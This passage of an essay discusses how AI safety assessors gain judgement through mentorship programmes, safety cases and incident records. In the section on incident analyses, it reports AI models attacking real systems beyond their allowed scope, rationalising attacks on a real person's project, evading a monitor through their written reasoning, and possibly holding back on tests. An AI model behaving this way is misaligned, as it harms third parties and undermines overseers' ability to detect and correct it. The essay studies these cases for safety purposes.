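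The best arrangement probably depends on the task. Work that requires a model's internal details or an unreleased version has to happen close to the developer. Outside assessors, regulators and organisations that use AI need people who have done such work but no longer depend on the developer for their pay. At present, people mostly move into industry, and Gonzalez's doubts about his colleagues suggest that few academics given leave to work there will return.

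Fixed-term secondments could help, particularly if they ran in both directions. An AI researcher might spend a year with an aircraft certification team while one of its engineers worked on model evaluations. The exchange would be of limited use if a confidentiality agreement stopped the engineer from describing any of the failures she had seen once she returned. The AI developer could let her discuss how a test had misled its designers while keeping the model's details secret, though it would sometimes be hard to explain the test's failure without revealing those details.

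## What mentorship programmes pass on

An engineer on secondment brings judgement learned from colleagues over many years. Many people who are new to AI safety start in a fellowship, which pairs them with an experienced researcher for a few months. It is fairly easy to find out where graduates of these programmes work, but harder to find out what they learned and whether that included assurance judgement.

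### Learning by taking part

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger compared several kinds of apprentice, including tailors in Liberia, midwives in Mexico and butchers in American supermarkets. Most of the apprentices who learned well got little formal teaching. They did real but minor jobs, where mistakes did little harm, and took on more responsibility as they improved. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation, meaning that the group accepts the newcomer as a future member and she starts at the edge of its work.

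The Liberian tailors taught the steps of making a garment in reverse order. An apprentice began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewed whole garments, and only then learned to cut the cloth. By then he had handled many finished garments and knew what each piece was for. An apprentice assessor could follow a similar order, first checking a finished evaluation report against the records behind it, then running tests that someone else had designed, and later designing her own. Eventually she would recommend whether to release a model, with a senior colleague able to overrule her.

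Some supermarkets put their apprentice butchers at a wrapping machine, out of sight of the people cutting the meat. The apprentices were doing useful work, but they weren't learning to cut. A newcomer to assurance is in the same position if she runs tests all day and never hears her seniors argue about whether the results are good enough.

Lave and Wenger explain how a newcomer becomes a full member of a group, which doesn't guarantee that what the newcomer learns is correct. Tailors soon find out about their mistakes because customers notice when trousers don't fit. AI assessors often have no such check, so their apprentices could learn the group's mistakes along with its skills.

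### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a non-profit that runs a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from smaller research groups. MATS accepts about 4 to 7% of applicants. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, applicants in practice need to have produced some research already.

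The next fellowship starts in January 2027 and lasts twelve weeks. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* and its application guide describe most of the stages:

| Stage | What the applicant or fellow does | Who judges or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Takes a 20-minute reasoning test and, for experimental research, tests of research taste or coding | MATS narrows the field, then mentors rank the applicants they want |
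| First weeks | Settles on a project | The mentor |
| Every week | Works on the project, normally for 40 hours | The mentor for at least an hour, and usually a research manager who helps with planning and obstacles |
| Midway | Submits a research plan | Reviewers |
| Final week | Presents the results at a symposium | Other AI safety researchers |
| Afterwards | Can apply to continue for 6 to 12 months | The mentor endorses the application, and reviewers assess the earlier work without knowing whose it is |

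About 80% of the fellows who apply for the extension get it. In January, MATS (2026) estimated that extensions made up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. Fellows may therefore learn much of what they know after the twelve weeks, when MATS expects them to work with a high degree of independence.

The guaranteed contact with a mentor adds up to twelve hours out of 480, whereas the Glasgow physicists spent about ninety hours with their Russian colleague in one week. But many fellows get much more. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a group at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, whose fellows work in its offices and typically spend a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. That would be about 100 hours over ten full-time weeks. Fellows also share offices, meals and housing, and Lave and Wenger found that apprentices learn a great deal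 from other apprentices.

Anthropic supervises a group within MATS and also has its own fellowship. In the MATS group, Anthropic researchers first pitch projects, and fellows try some for about a week before stating their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions, and others may join the meetings. The work usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, and fellows often go on to jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research. A company's researchers can pass on habits they formed while working on models that outsiders have not seen, but a research project does not in itself give a fellow any part in deciding whether to release a model.

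### Research taste and assurance judgement

Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about the skills they needed. In the resulting study, it calls research taste perhaps "the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions and judge results without constant guidance. It includes knowing how large a project to attempt and what to do first.

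Employers said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish fellows who could work alone from those who did well only under close supervision. They relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on the opinion of a colleague they trusted. Several wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering taste, speed, communication and independence. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

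MATS calls the study a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in finding that mentorship matters because it arranges mentorship. The complaint about three-month projects is more credible because it is a criticism of MATS's own format.

Research taste overlaps with assurance judgement, since both require a sense of when a result is too good to be true. But a researcher chooses what to investigate next, while an assessor decides whether to trust a system now. Suppose a fellow invents a method that catches 80% of the models that deliberately underperform on tests. A researcher with good taste would pursue it, since it could make an excellent paper, but an assessor ruling on one particular model has to consider whether it is among the 20% that the method misses.

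An assessor also can't ignore a dull hazard the way a researcher can drop a dull question. Researchers usually find out within months whether a project has worked, so their taste gets more correction than an assessor's judgement does.

MATS mainly gives fellows practice in research taste. They finish with a plan and a presentation of their findings, but they don't decide whether a system is safe enough. Some projects come closer to assurance, such as one group in the autumn of 2026 that was set up to study whether models try to satisfy their overseers' checks instead of their developers' intentions. Anyone doing that work has to learn to doubt a result that shows no problem. Even these fellows are still some distance from the people who will act on the evidence.

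Company jobs can also separate research from product work. Employers told MATS that at frontier companies, one group explores new safety methods and another builds them into products, where a fix for harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS concluded that this product work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". The companies mostly fill those jobs with engineers they already employ, so fellows who want the experience may have to get hired into another role first and then move.

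### Four years beside assurance specialists

SAINTS, the University of York's doctoral centre in safe AI, is closer to an apprenticeship in assurance. Its director, Ibrahim Habli, is one of the York researchers who criticised alignment safety cases, and its students are based at the university's Institute for Safe Autonomy, where assurance is a main research subject.

The PhD takes four years full-time. The University of York's *Frequently asked questions* describe six months with a good deal of teaching and group work, then more independent research and a period working in industry or the public sector. The centre plans to admit about twelve students a year for five years, for a total of about 60, which is half the size of one recent MATS cohort.

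Students at the SAINTS CDT come from law, philosophy and the health sciences as well as computing. Colin Paterson, who designs their training, says in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that the modules should let them "speak the same language" about assuring AI systems. The modules teach interactional expertise, and the placements could then add assurance judgement. One partner is NATS, which handles about 2.5 million flights a year and needs safety approval for its systems. If NATS lets students attend the relevant meetings, they might hear engineers argue about whether a new tool for air traffic controllers is safe enough.

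The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI* lists over thirty partners, including regulators and charities, so students' experiences will vary. A partner that only supplies data for a thesis will teach much less than one that gives the student a small part in a real safety review.

York therefore seems more likely than MATS to teach assurance judgement, though not necessarily about frontier AI. Its research concentrates on autonomous systems that work in changing surroundings, and a student could graduate without assessing a frontier model. The case for York is also based on the design of its course, because the first students started in September 2024 and the full-time ones will not finish until about 2028.

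### Trained or selected?

In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni. Of those who finished before 2026, 75% were working in AI safety or security. About 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active.

These figures don't separate what MATS taught people from how well it chose them. If 60% of the earlier fellows would have found such jobs anyway, the programme added 15 percentage points; if 75% would have, it added nothing to the total, though it may still have made people better at their jobs. In a 2024 study for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that "identification does a lot of the heavy lifting", since the main programme then lasted only ten weeks. They found it more reliable to pick applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch.

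A fellowship can also help someone get a job without teaching them much. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Connections can also help pass on tacit knowledge, since a researcher with a puzzling result needs to know whom to ask.

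MATS tries to measure its fellows, but an unsigned analysis of records from MATS (2026) shows how hard this is. Coding-test scores predicted who was admitted, but not how mentors later rated the admitted fellows. The test may still be useful, because most low scorers had already been rejected. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The remaining variation cannot be attributed to training alone, because ratings also depend on the project and on how generous the mentor is.

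Mentors score each fellow on technical skill in the field, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not on assurance judgement. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in these scores, so mentors seem mostly to record a general impression. Reviewers' grades for the research plans are also inconclusive, because they correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. The correlation was 0.23 in one cohort and 0.06 two cohorts later, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

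The closest thing to a direct measure of research taste is a test in which applicants assess an imaginary research project. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it for the summer 2026 programme. Mentors wanted 47% of those in the top band and 12% of those in the bottom band. Mentors had chosen whether to use the test, and some apparently considered the results when choosing applicants, so the agreement between scores and mentors' choices is partly circular. Another 24 applicants who were flagged for misusing AI scored about as well on average as the top band. Most importantly, applicants took the test before the fellowship began, so it can only measure the research taste they already had.

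MATS could learn more by giving a similar test at the end of the programme, and by giving both tests to people who narrowly missed a place. For the summer 2026 programme, it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. If the fellows improved more than people on the waiting list who never got a place, training would be a good explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because some of those who missed out would join rival programmes and learn there. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests a longitudinal study of several training programmes, but acknowledges that other differences between their participants could confuse the results.

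The tests could cover assurance judgement by including old evaluation reports whose flaws were discovered later. Each person would write down whether the evidence justified release, and why, before learning what had gone wrong. The tests would also need to include sound reports, or participants would soon learn to reject everything.

### A field full of beginners

Even a programme that teaches well needs enough experienced people to act as mentors, and fast growth makes them scarce. Suppose a field doubles in size every d years and nobody leaves. Only the people who were already there two years ago have two years' experience, and they now make up 2^(−2/d) of the field. The share with less experience is therefore

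1 − 2^(−2/d).

The faster the field grows, the fewer possible mentors it has for each newcomer. If it doubles every two years, 50% of its members have been in it for less than two years, compared with 29% if it doubles every four years. These doubling times are assumptions. If it takes four years to become a good mentor, a field of 1,000 people that doubles every two years has 250 possible mentors and about 293 people who arrived in the past year. If it doubles every four years, it has 500 possible mentors and about 159 new arrivals.

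If a field had always doubled in size every two years, only about one person in 180 would have at least 15 years of experience, the minimum that aviation designees usually have.

If people leave and the field still grows at the same rate, the share of beginners will usually be higher, because newcomers have to replace those who left. But the formula counts only years spent in the field, so an engineer with two decades in aviation counts as a beginner on the day she joins an AI company, although she may have better assurance judgement than the people training her.

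Employers confirmed the shortage in the MATS interviews. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision. This makes sense for each employer, but it leaves beginners fewer places to learn, so there are fewer mentors a few years later. AI tools could make this worse if they take over the simple tasks that beginners start with.

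MATS's new residency may bring some experienced people into AI safety. It will take up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months, including people moving from neighbouring fields, and the problems it wants them to work on include safety cases. A safety engineer with a strong research record could apply, and she would bring her judgement into the field. But the residency gives people time and money for their own projects, so she might not have anyone to pass that judgement on to.

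### Inheriting a mentor's blind spots

When mentors are scarce, each one has a lot of influence. Learners copy some habits without noticing, as Collins described, and these habits can be harmful as well as useful. If a mentor always judges a model by its average score and never reads the full records, her fellows may not realise there was anything to read. Those who become mentors will teach the next group the same way.

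Selection can reinforce this. Mentors choose fellows partly for their taste, and may recognise good taste most easily when it resembles their own. The 2026 analysis of MATS's records also found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than other references did. Such referees probably know what the work requires, but the preference puts a nuclear engineer at a disadvantage if nobody in AI safety has worked with her.

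A short project also narrows a fellow's attention. After the summer 2023 programme, fellows told MATS that their understanding of the main research agendas had risen by an average of 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. But one participant said the programme had made them concentrate on a few areas and read less widely, which might have left them with a worse understanding of the rest.

When choosing mentors, MATS has asked a range of advisers to rate them, giving special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. It has also used fellows' ratings of returning mentors. These ratings should keep one fashionable research agenda from taking every place, but they are less likely to reveal a mistake that nearly everyone in the field makes, since the advisers may make it too.

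York's students could inherit the opposite mistake. When the centre was announced, Habli told the Lloyd's Register Foundation that established safety methods meant "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". That is useful for AI researchers to hear if they have never read a safety case from another industry. But a student who takes it too far might trust a method for AI that was designed for machines that behave the same way in testing as in use.

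York students and MATS fellows would both benefit from a second mentor from the other tradition. An AI researcher could show a York student how a model might recognise that it is being tested, and an assurance specialist could ask a MATS fellow what decisions her results would justify. The two mentors would sometimes disagree in front of the student, who would then have to judge which argument was better. That is closer to an assessor's job than copying either mentor.

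## What written records preserve

A mentor can teach only a few people at a time, and when she leaves, her judgement is lost unless somebody has learned it or written it down. A document can reach people she will never meet. The laser and sapphire studies found that ordinary scientific papers leave out much of what a newcomer needs, but scientists and engineers can also write other kinds of record.

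### Reporting how hard it was

Collins ended his sapphire study by proposing that experimenters also state in their papers how hard a result was to get at first and how hard it still is. His sample wording describes a team that took 17 months and around 165 runs of about a day each to get its first result. The team now needs about seven two-hour runs for each new sample, with a range of one to 13. From this "second order measure" of skill, as Collins called it, readers can learn how much practice the work takes, but not how to do it.

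Such figures would help other laboratories decide when to give up. If the Russians had published figures like those in Collins's sample, the Glasgow group's twenty failed suspensions would have looked like an early stage of the work.

In a safety test, the number of attempts also affects how far a pass can be trusted. Mistakes in the sapphire experiment nearly always made the reading too low, so a high reading was convincing even after 165 runs. But a dangerous AI model might pass a safety test by luck. If the chance of that is 5% on each try, and the developer keeps adjusting the test and running it again, the chance of at least one pass in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An assessor who hears only about the pass can't tell whether it came on the first try or the twentieth. AI developers therefore have a stronger reason than physicists to report failed attempts, though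 they probably also have a stronger motive to leave them out.

### Drawings, films and transcripts

A longer description also helps, but only up to a point. The American laboratory that telephoned the people who wrote the unusually detailed laser article already had their scale drawings and tolerances. Collins reports that, because of the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them.

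The call confirmed a number and also changed the laboratory's plan. If the authors suggested graphite, they could have printed the suggestion in one line, but they would have had to guess that a reader would want an alternative. Conversation can reduce this problem, called mismatched salience, because the learner can describe her own workshop first.

A film can show some things that words can't, such as how much grease is on a thread. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) mentions a journal that requires scientists to film their techniques for this reason. But someone still has to decide what to film. A film that started after the crystal was hung in its thread would have missed the experimenter rubbing that thread behind his ear.

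AI assessors have an advantage in record-keeping because software can keep a full transcript of what a model wrote and did during a test, whether or not anyone thought it important at the time. Investigators can return to the transcript years later with a new question. They seldom have a comparable record of the assessors' judgement, such as which transcripts the assessors read twice or why they dismissed an odd result in conversation.

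### Reasons, assumptions and the Nimrod

A safety case can preserve some of that judgement if engineers keep it up to date. Suppose an aircraft's designers decide that a hot pipe near a fuel tank is safe because fuel cannot reach it. They record this reason and the assumption behind it, that nobody will refuel the aircraft in flight. Twenty years later, another team adds equipment for in-flight refuelling. The original designers have retired, but the new team can search for every argument that relied on the old assumption and check it again. A drawing of the aircraft would show the pipe and the tank, but not that the pipe's safety depended on this assumption.

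The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, to a hazard much like this one. It caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The inquiry concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had fitted the duct around 1969, extended the system around 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment around 1989.

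The Nimrod's safety case was finished the year before the fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009). *The Nimrod Review* called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said that it missed the key dangers, in a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the danger of fire from the duct, and had not told the ministry how much was unfinished. The ministry's team then closed the remaining hazards on inadequate grounds.

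The Review traced this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look hard for evidence that it wasn't, and the work became form-filling. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes the Review as outspoken about this culture of paper safety.

Investigators who start from a crash already know which hazard to look for, so their conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss relies partly on hindsight. The open hazards in the actual safety case are better evidence that it was bad, because anyone could have counted them before the aircraft took off.

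A bad safety case can be worse than none if people trust it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the Nimrod safety case gave a false sense of security and drew resources away from managing safety. It also quotes Lord Cullen's view, from his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

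Haddon-Cave proposed six principles for better safety cases, which Risktec lists as succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The "home-grown" principle matters most for tacit knowledge. People who fly and repair an aircraft know things that a contractor does not, and they learn more about its dangers by arguing over the safety case themselves than by receiving a finished one.

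It is hard to keep a record short without losing important information. The single chart about the shuttle's seals that reached NASA headquarters in 1985 left out the effect of cold. Haddon-Cave (2017) did not want engineers to shorten their reasoning into slides, and recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry that he had advised against the widespread use of PowerPoint. A short safety case can work if each claim refers to the evidence and doubts behind it, and if somebody follows those references.

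### Lessons that nobody looks up

NASA set up a searchable database, the Lessons Learned Information System, to preserve what engineers learn from failures. A General Accounting Office survey of NASA's programme and project managers, published in January 2002, found that they did not routinely collect or share lessons. Managers mentioned a lack of time and a feeling that NASA did not tolerate mistakes. When NASA's inspector general audited the system in 2012, managers still rarely consulted it or contributed to it, although they were required to under NASA's rules. Some thought it was out of date and hard to use.

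Better software would solve only part of the problem, because the engineer who most needs a lesson about a valve may not think to search for valves. Visitors to the laser laboratories had the same difficulty when their hosts answered questions but volunteered nothing. A colleague who knows what the engineer is working on can mention the valve without being asked.

The audits measured whether managers used the database, not whether projects repeated old mistakes. Some lessons probably spread through design reviews and conversation. An organisation can also put a lesson where people will see it without searching for it. If a test once gave a false pass because a sensor was cold, the test procedure can include a step to warm the sensor and a sentence explaining why. Without that sentence, a later engineer in a hurry may delete the step.

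### System cards, risk reports and incident analyses

AI developers publish several kinds of safety document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and their results. A risk report explains how dangerous a company thinks its models are and why it considers its safeguards adequate. An incident analysis examines something that went wrong.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

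The analysis revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier documents. The two main causes it identified were reasoning biased towards carrying on with the task, and recklessness. System cards had already described milder forms of both. For instance, one model had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning that the problems could become this severe. A system card can record a worrying result without showing how serious it is.

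Anthropic's August risk report described a monitoring system meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The company later ran part of that system on the records of three incidents and found that it would probably have missed the worst one, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Someone who reads only the August report and METR's criticism of its wording on research speed will not learn about this weakness unless Anthropic adds a note to the report.

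### Keeping the rejected explanation

In July, Anthropic reported finding three of the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In its September analysis, Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it had relied only on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic kept the old explanation alongside the new one, so a new assessor can see a mistake that experienced people found tempting and the evidence that changed their minds. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the investigators asked the copies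 directly whether the evidence was real, and nobody had asked the original model. But it makes it hard to argue that Mythos 5 could not recognise a real system.

The analysis also states the limitations of each method. AI graders classified much of the material, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. In 4% of the answers the investigators examined, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text repeatedly suggested that Mythos 5 was rationalising. They also offer an innocent explanation, that the model was openly writing an argument for continuing and the tool may simply have described it.

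They also acknowledged that they had not found a definitive root cause. They checked whether training had encouraged biased reasoning, but found that such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected two factual errors and stated what the earlier version had said.

Anthropic mentions that its researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief, but it does not describe their positions. Someone investigating the same question later might learn more from those disagreements than from the wording everyone eventually accepted.

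### Two accounts of one incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic have both written accounts of a separate incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that the incident caused no real-world harm but treats it as serious.

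Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the institute's full findings in the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They tested whether the model had made an honest mistake about who was real. In a simulation, they edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although the more information they added, the more often it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples.

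The most useful part for someone learning to judge such records may be a list of 15 kinds of justification that Järviniemi and colleagues considered clearly invalid, with their reasons. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way. An experienced reviewer might only have felt that something was wrong with the model's reasoning. The list turns some of that feeling into examples that a junior colleague can study, though the next model may well give invalid justifications of a kind the list doesn't cover.

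Järviniemi and colleagues also explain which conclusions they did not draw. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. They found that newer Anthropic models attacked less, but did not attribute this to better alignment, since those models were also more likely to suspect an alignment test. They also warn that they chose their quoted excerpts for clarity.

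Having accounts from two organisations makes it harder to read too much into a single number. Both ran simulations based on the summer's incidents:

| Model | Anthropic: runs with at least one severely harmful action | AISI: runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's measure included other acts, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester was designed to draw out bad behaviour. The scenarios differed too. A summary that gave only the last figure in either column would mislead readers about how safe Mythos 5.1 is.

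The two organisations agree that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and that the model was the worst of those they compared. They shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked entirely independently. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

### Matching documents to knowledge

Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge help to explain why no single document is enough. Ostensive knowledge, for example, has to be shown, and nobody writes down a habit whose importance they have not recognised. The matches below are a judgement based on these cases:

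| Document | What it can preserve | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental report that counts failed attempts | Mismatched salience: how long a reader should persist | Ostensive: how much care is enough |
| Film or full transcript | Ostensive, and unrecognised details that someone may notice later | Mismatched salience: which moments matter |
| Maintained safety case | Mismatched salience: reasons and stated assumptions | Unrecognised: assumptions nobody knew they were making |
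| Lessons-learned database | Formerly unrecognised dangers that a failure has exposed | Mismatched salience: the reader may not know what to search for |
| System card | Mismatched salience: how the developer ran its tests | Ostensive: how a worrying result differs from a harmless one |
| Risk report | Concealed knowledge, for reviewers who see the full version | Concealed knowledge, for everyone else |
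| Incident analysis | Unrecognised weaknesses, and ostensive examples of bad reasoning | Concealed details, and arguments among the investigators |

The table omits uncognizable knowledge, which people use without knowing how, because none of these documents conveys much of it. Collins thought none had passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups either, because both already shared the broad language of science. Records probably work best between people who have that much in common. A nuclear engineer reading an AI transcript, or an AI researcher reading a reactor's safety case, may need someone to explain it.

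### One decision, written down

Anthropic's September analysis also describes a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, including impossible tasks where the right response was to stop. Staff doubted the quality of these tasks, and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

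The account is candid, but Anthropic published it after learning how the decision had turned out. A record written on the day of the decision would preserve people's doubts before hindsight could change them, and could list evidence that should make them reconsider. The following invented record concerns the model that failed all 100 attempts to break into a practice network. Eleven of those attempts ended oddly early.

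- Decision, 3 March: release the model to existing business customers only, with monitoring for attempted break-ins. The head of evaluations decided, and one assessor disagreed.
- Difficulty: we took six weeks and four versions of the network to build a test that a skilled person could finish. A broken tool made every attempt fail in the first two versions, and we nearly reported those failures as a result.
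- Evidence: no successes in 100 attempts, so the success rate in this test is probably below 3%. In eleven attempts the model reached the last machine and stopped.
- Failed attempts to explain the stops: giving the model twice as long changed nothing. We spent a week on a more realistic network but could not make it convincing. We then restarted the eleven attempts from the point where the model had stopped, with a hint, and it got in twice.
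- Explanation rejected: faulty tools, because a tester finished the task with the same ones.
- Explanations still open: the model needed better instructions, or it held back.
- Doubt: the assessor who disagreed thinks the eleven endings look deliberate but cannot say why. Attempts 14 and 52 are the clearest examples. Compare them with attempts 9 and 30, which are ordinary failures.
- Assumption: customers cannot run the model for more than eight hours without a person checking it.
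- Reopen the decision if the model gets in without a hint, if any customer gets longer runs, or if the next model stops in the same way even once. "Consistent with the previous model" is not a reason to close the question. Otherwise, review it on 1 June.

The line about attempts 14 and 52 preserves something the assessor could not put into words, because a newcomer can open those transcripts and look. The last line is meant to stop an odd result from becoming a precedent, as damage to the shuttle's seals did. It could still fail if people keep waiving it, as NASA did with its launch constraint. Anyone who waives a condition should therefore have to add their name and reasons to the same record, where the next person considering a waiver will see how many came before.

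## How AI tools affect the training of safety engineers

An engineer writing a decision record like that one has to ask her colleagues what they tried and why one of them disagreed. An AI tool can now draft the record and a first list of hazards in minutes. This saves experts time, but it may take away the work through which junior engineers learn from them. Most of the research on this problem is theoretical, and little of it deals with safety engineers.

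### Paying for knowledge with work

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) treats a junior job as an exchange in which novices do routine work for low wages so that they can pick up tacit knowledge from the experts they work with. If machines can do the routine work more cheaply, experts have less reason to take novices on.

In this economic model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. A novice ends up with the skill of the best expert she worked with, or with the quality of her own new idea if that is higher. The stock of tacit knowledge, k, sets the general level of experts' skill, and it changes from one generation to the next:

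k(next) = (L + ν)^θ × k(now).

Here L is the amount of routine work novices do, which determines how many experts each novice meets. The society's capacity for new ideas is ν, and θ measures how widely experts differ in skill. Knowledge grows if L + ν is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less.

When experts have a lot to teach, novices will work for almost nothing, and experts give them work up to L = ρ/c, where ρ is the cost of machines and c measures how quickly novices become harder to supervise as they take on more work. The novices would pay to learn more, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against a skill they don't have yet, so experts use more machines than would be best for later generations.

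In one of Ide's illustrations, c = 1, θ = 0.5 and ν = 0. If machines cost 1.2, knowledge grows by about 10% a generation, since √1.2 is about 1.10. If the cost falls to 1.05, growth slows to about 2.5%. At 0.75, the next generation knows about 13% less than the last. The decline then reinforces itself because novices have less to gain from less skilled experts, so they ask for higher wages, and experts turn to machines even more.

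Ide's central result is that when knowledge has been growing, cheaper machines make people better off at first but worse off in the long run. To illustrate how large the loss could be, Ide assumes that the American economy grows by 2% a year and that about two-thirds of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Automating 5% of entry-level work would then lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% by about 0.35. With 30% automated, output is 7% higher after ten years than without automation, but it falls behind after about 35 years and is about 20% lower after a century.

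Ide says that this estimate is not a formal calibration and leaves out possible benefits such as new kinds of junior job. It is also very sensitive to its assumptions. With other values that Ide considers for θ and for the share of growth that comes from tacit knowledge, the loss from automating 30% of entry-level work ranges from 0.04 to 0.54 points a year.

Most of the evidence that automation is already weakening skills is anecdotal. For example, Ide cites a chief of surgery who complained that new surgeons had mainly watched robot-assisted operations instead of performing them.

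### When automation helps

In the model, automation does no further harm if learning has already collapsed, because there is little knowledge left to lose. Knowledge also cannot decline if people have enough new ideas of their own (ν of at least 1). In another version of the model, Ide finds that technology can speed up learning if it creates new tasks for novices, or if it saves experts so much time that they run more projects and take on more novices overall. Automating tasks that teach nothing also does no harm.

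A safety team could use these conditions to decide what to automate. A junior assessor loses little training if software formats her tables, but more if it reads the test records for her. The apprentice butchers would likewise have lost little if a machine had wrapped the meat.

Checking AI tools might also become a useful job for junior engineers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a hazard-analysis method called STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. STPA covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions and poor control as well as by broken parts. The analysis identified hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors. A novice who did this work with a senior engineer could learn a lot about how safety analyses go wrong.

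Ide also warns against judging the effect by the number of junior jobs, because automation can move novices from the best experts to weaker ones without reducing that number. This matters even more in safety work, where the best experts are hard to identify. In the model, a novice always keeps the best skill she encounters, but a real novice assessor might copy the most confident colleague instead.

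AI advisers have a different effect from machines that replace novices. Ide cites a study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by 30% among the less skilled. In Ide's model, an adviser raises weaker experts to its own level, but novices who watch them learn only what those experts knew without it. Novices who expect such help later also have less reason to learn now. This can make a growing economy stagnate at the adviser's level.

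The model holds that level fixed, which is unrealistic because AI is improving quickly. Better advisers could keep raising output even while people's own knowledge declined. In safety engineering, though, people would then become less and less able to tell when the adviser was wrong.

### The competence shadow

Ide's model deals with generations, but an AI tool can also affect a single piece of work. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers what happens when an engineer starts from an AI-generated hazard analysis and reviews it. The "shadow" is the narrowing of her thinking to what the AI is able to see. Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

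1. Domain knowledge is understanding how the system works and how failures spread through it.
2. Standards expertise is knowing what the safety standards require and how approval works.
3. Operational experience is knowing how systems have actually failed, as opposed to how theory predicts they should.
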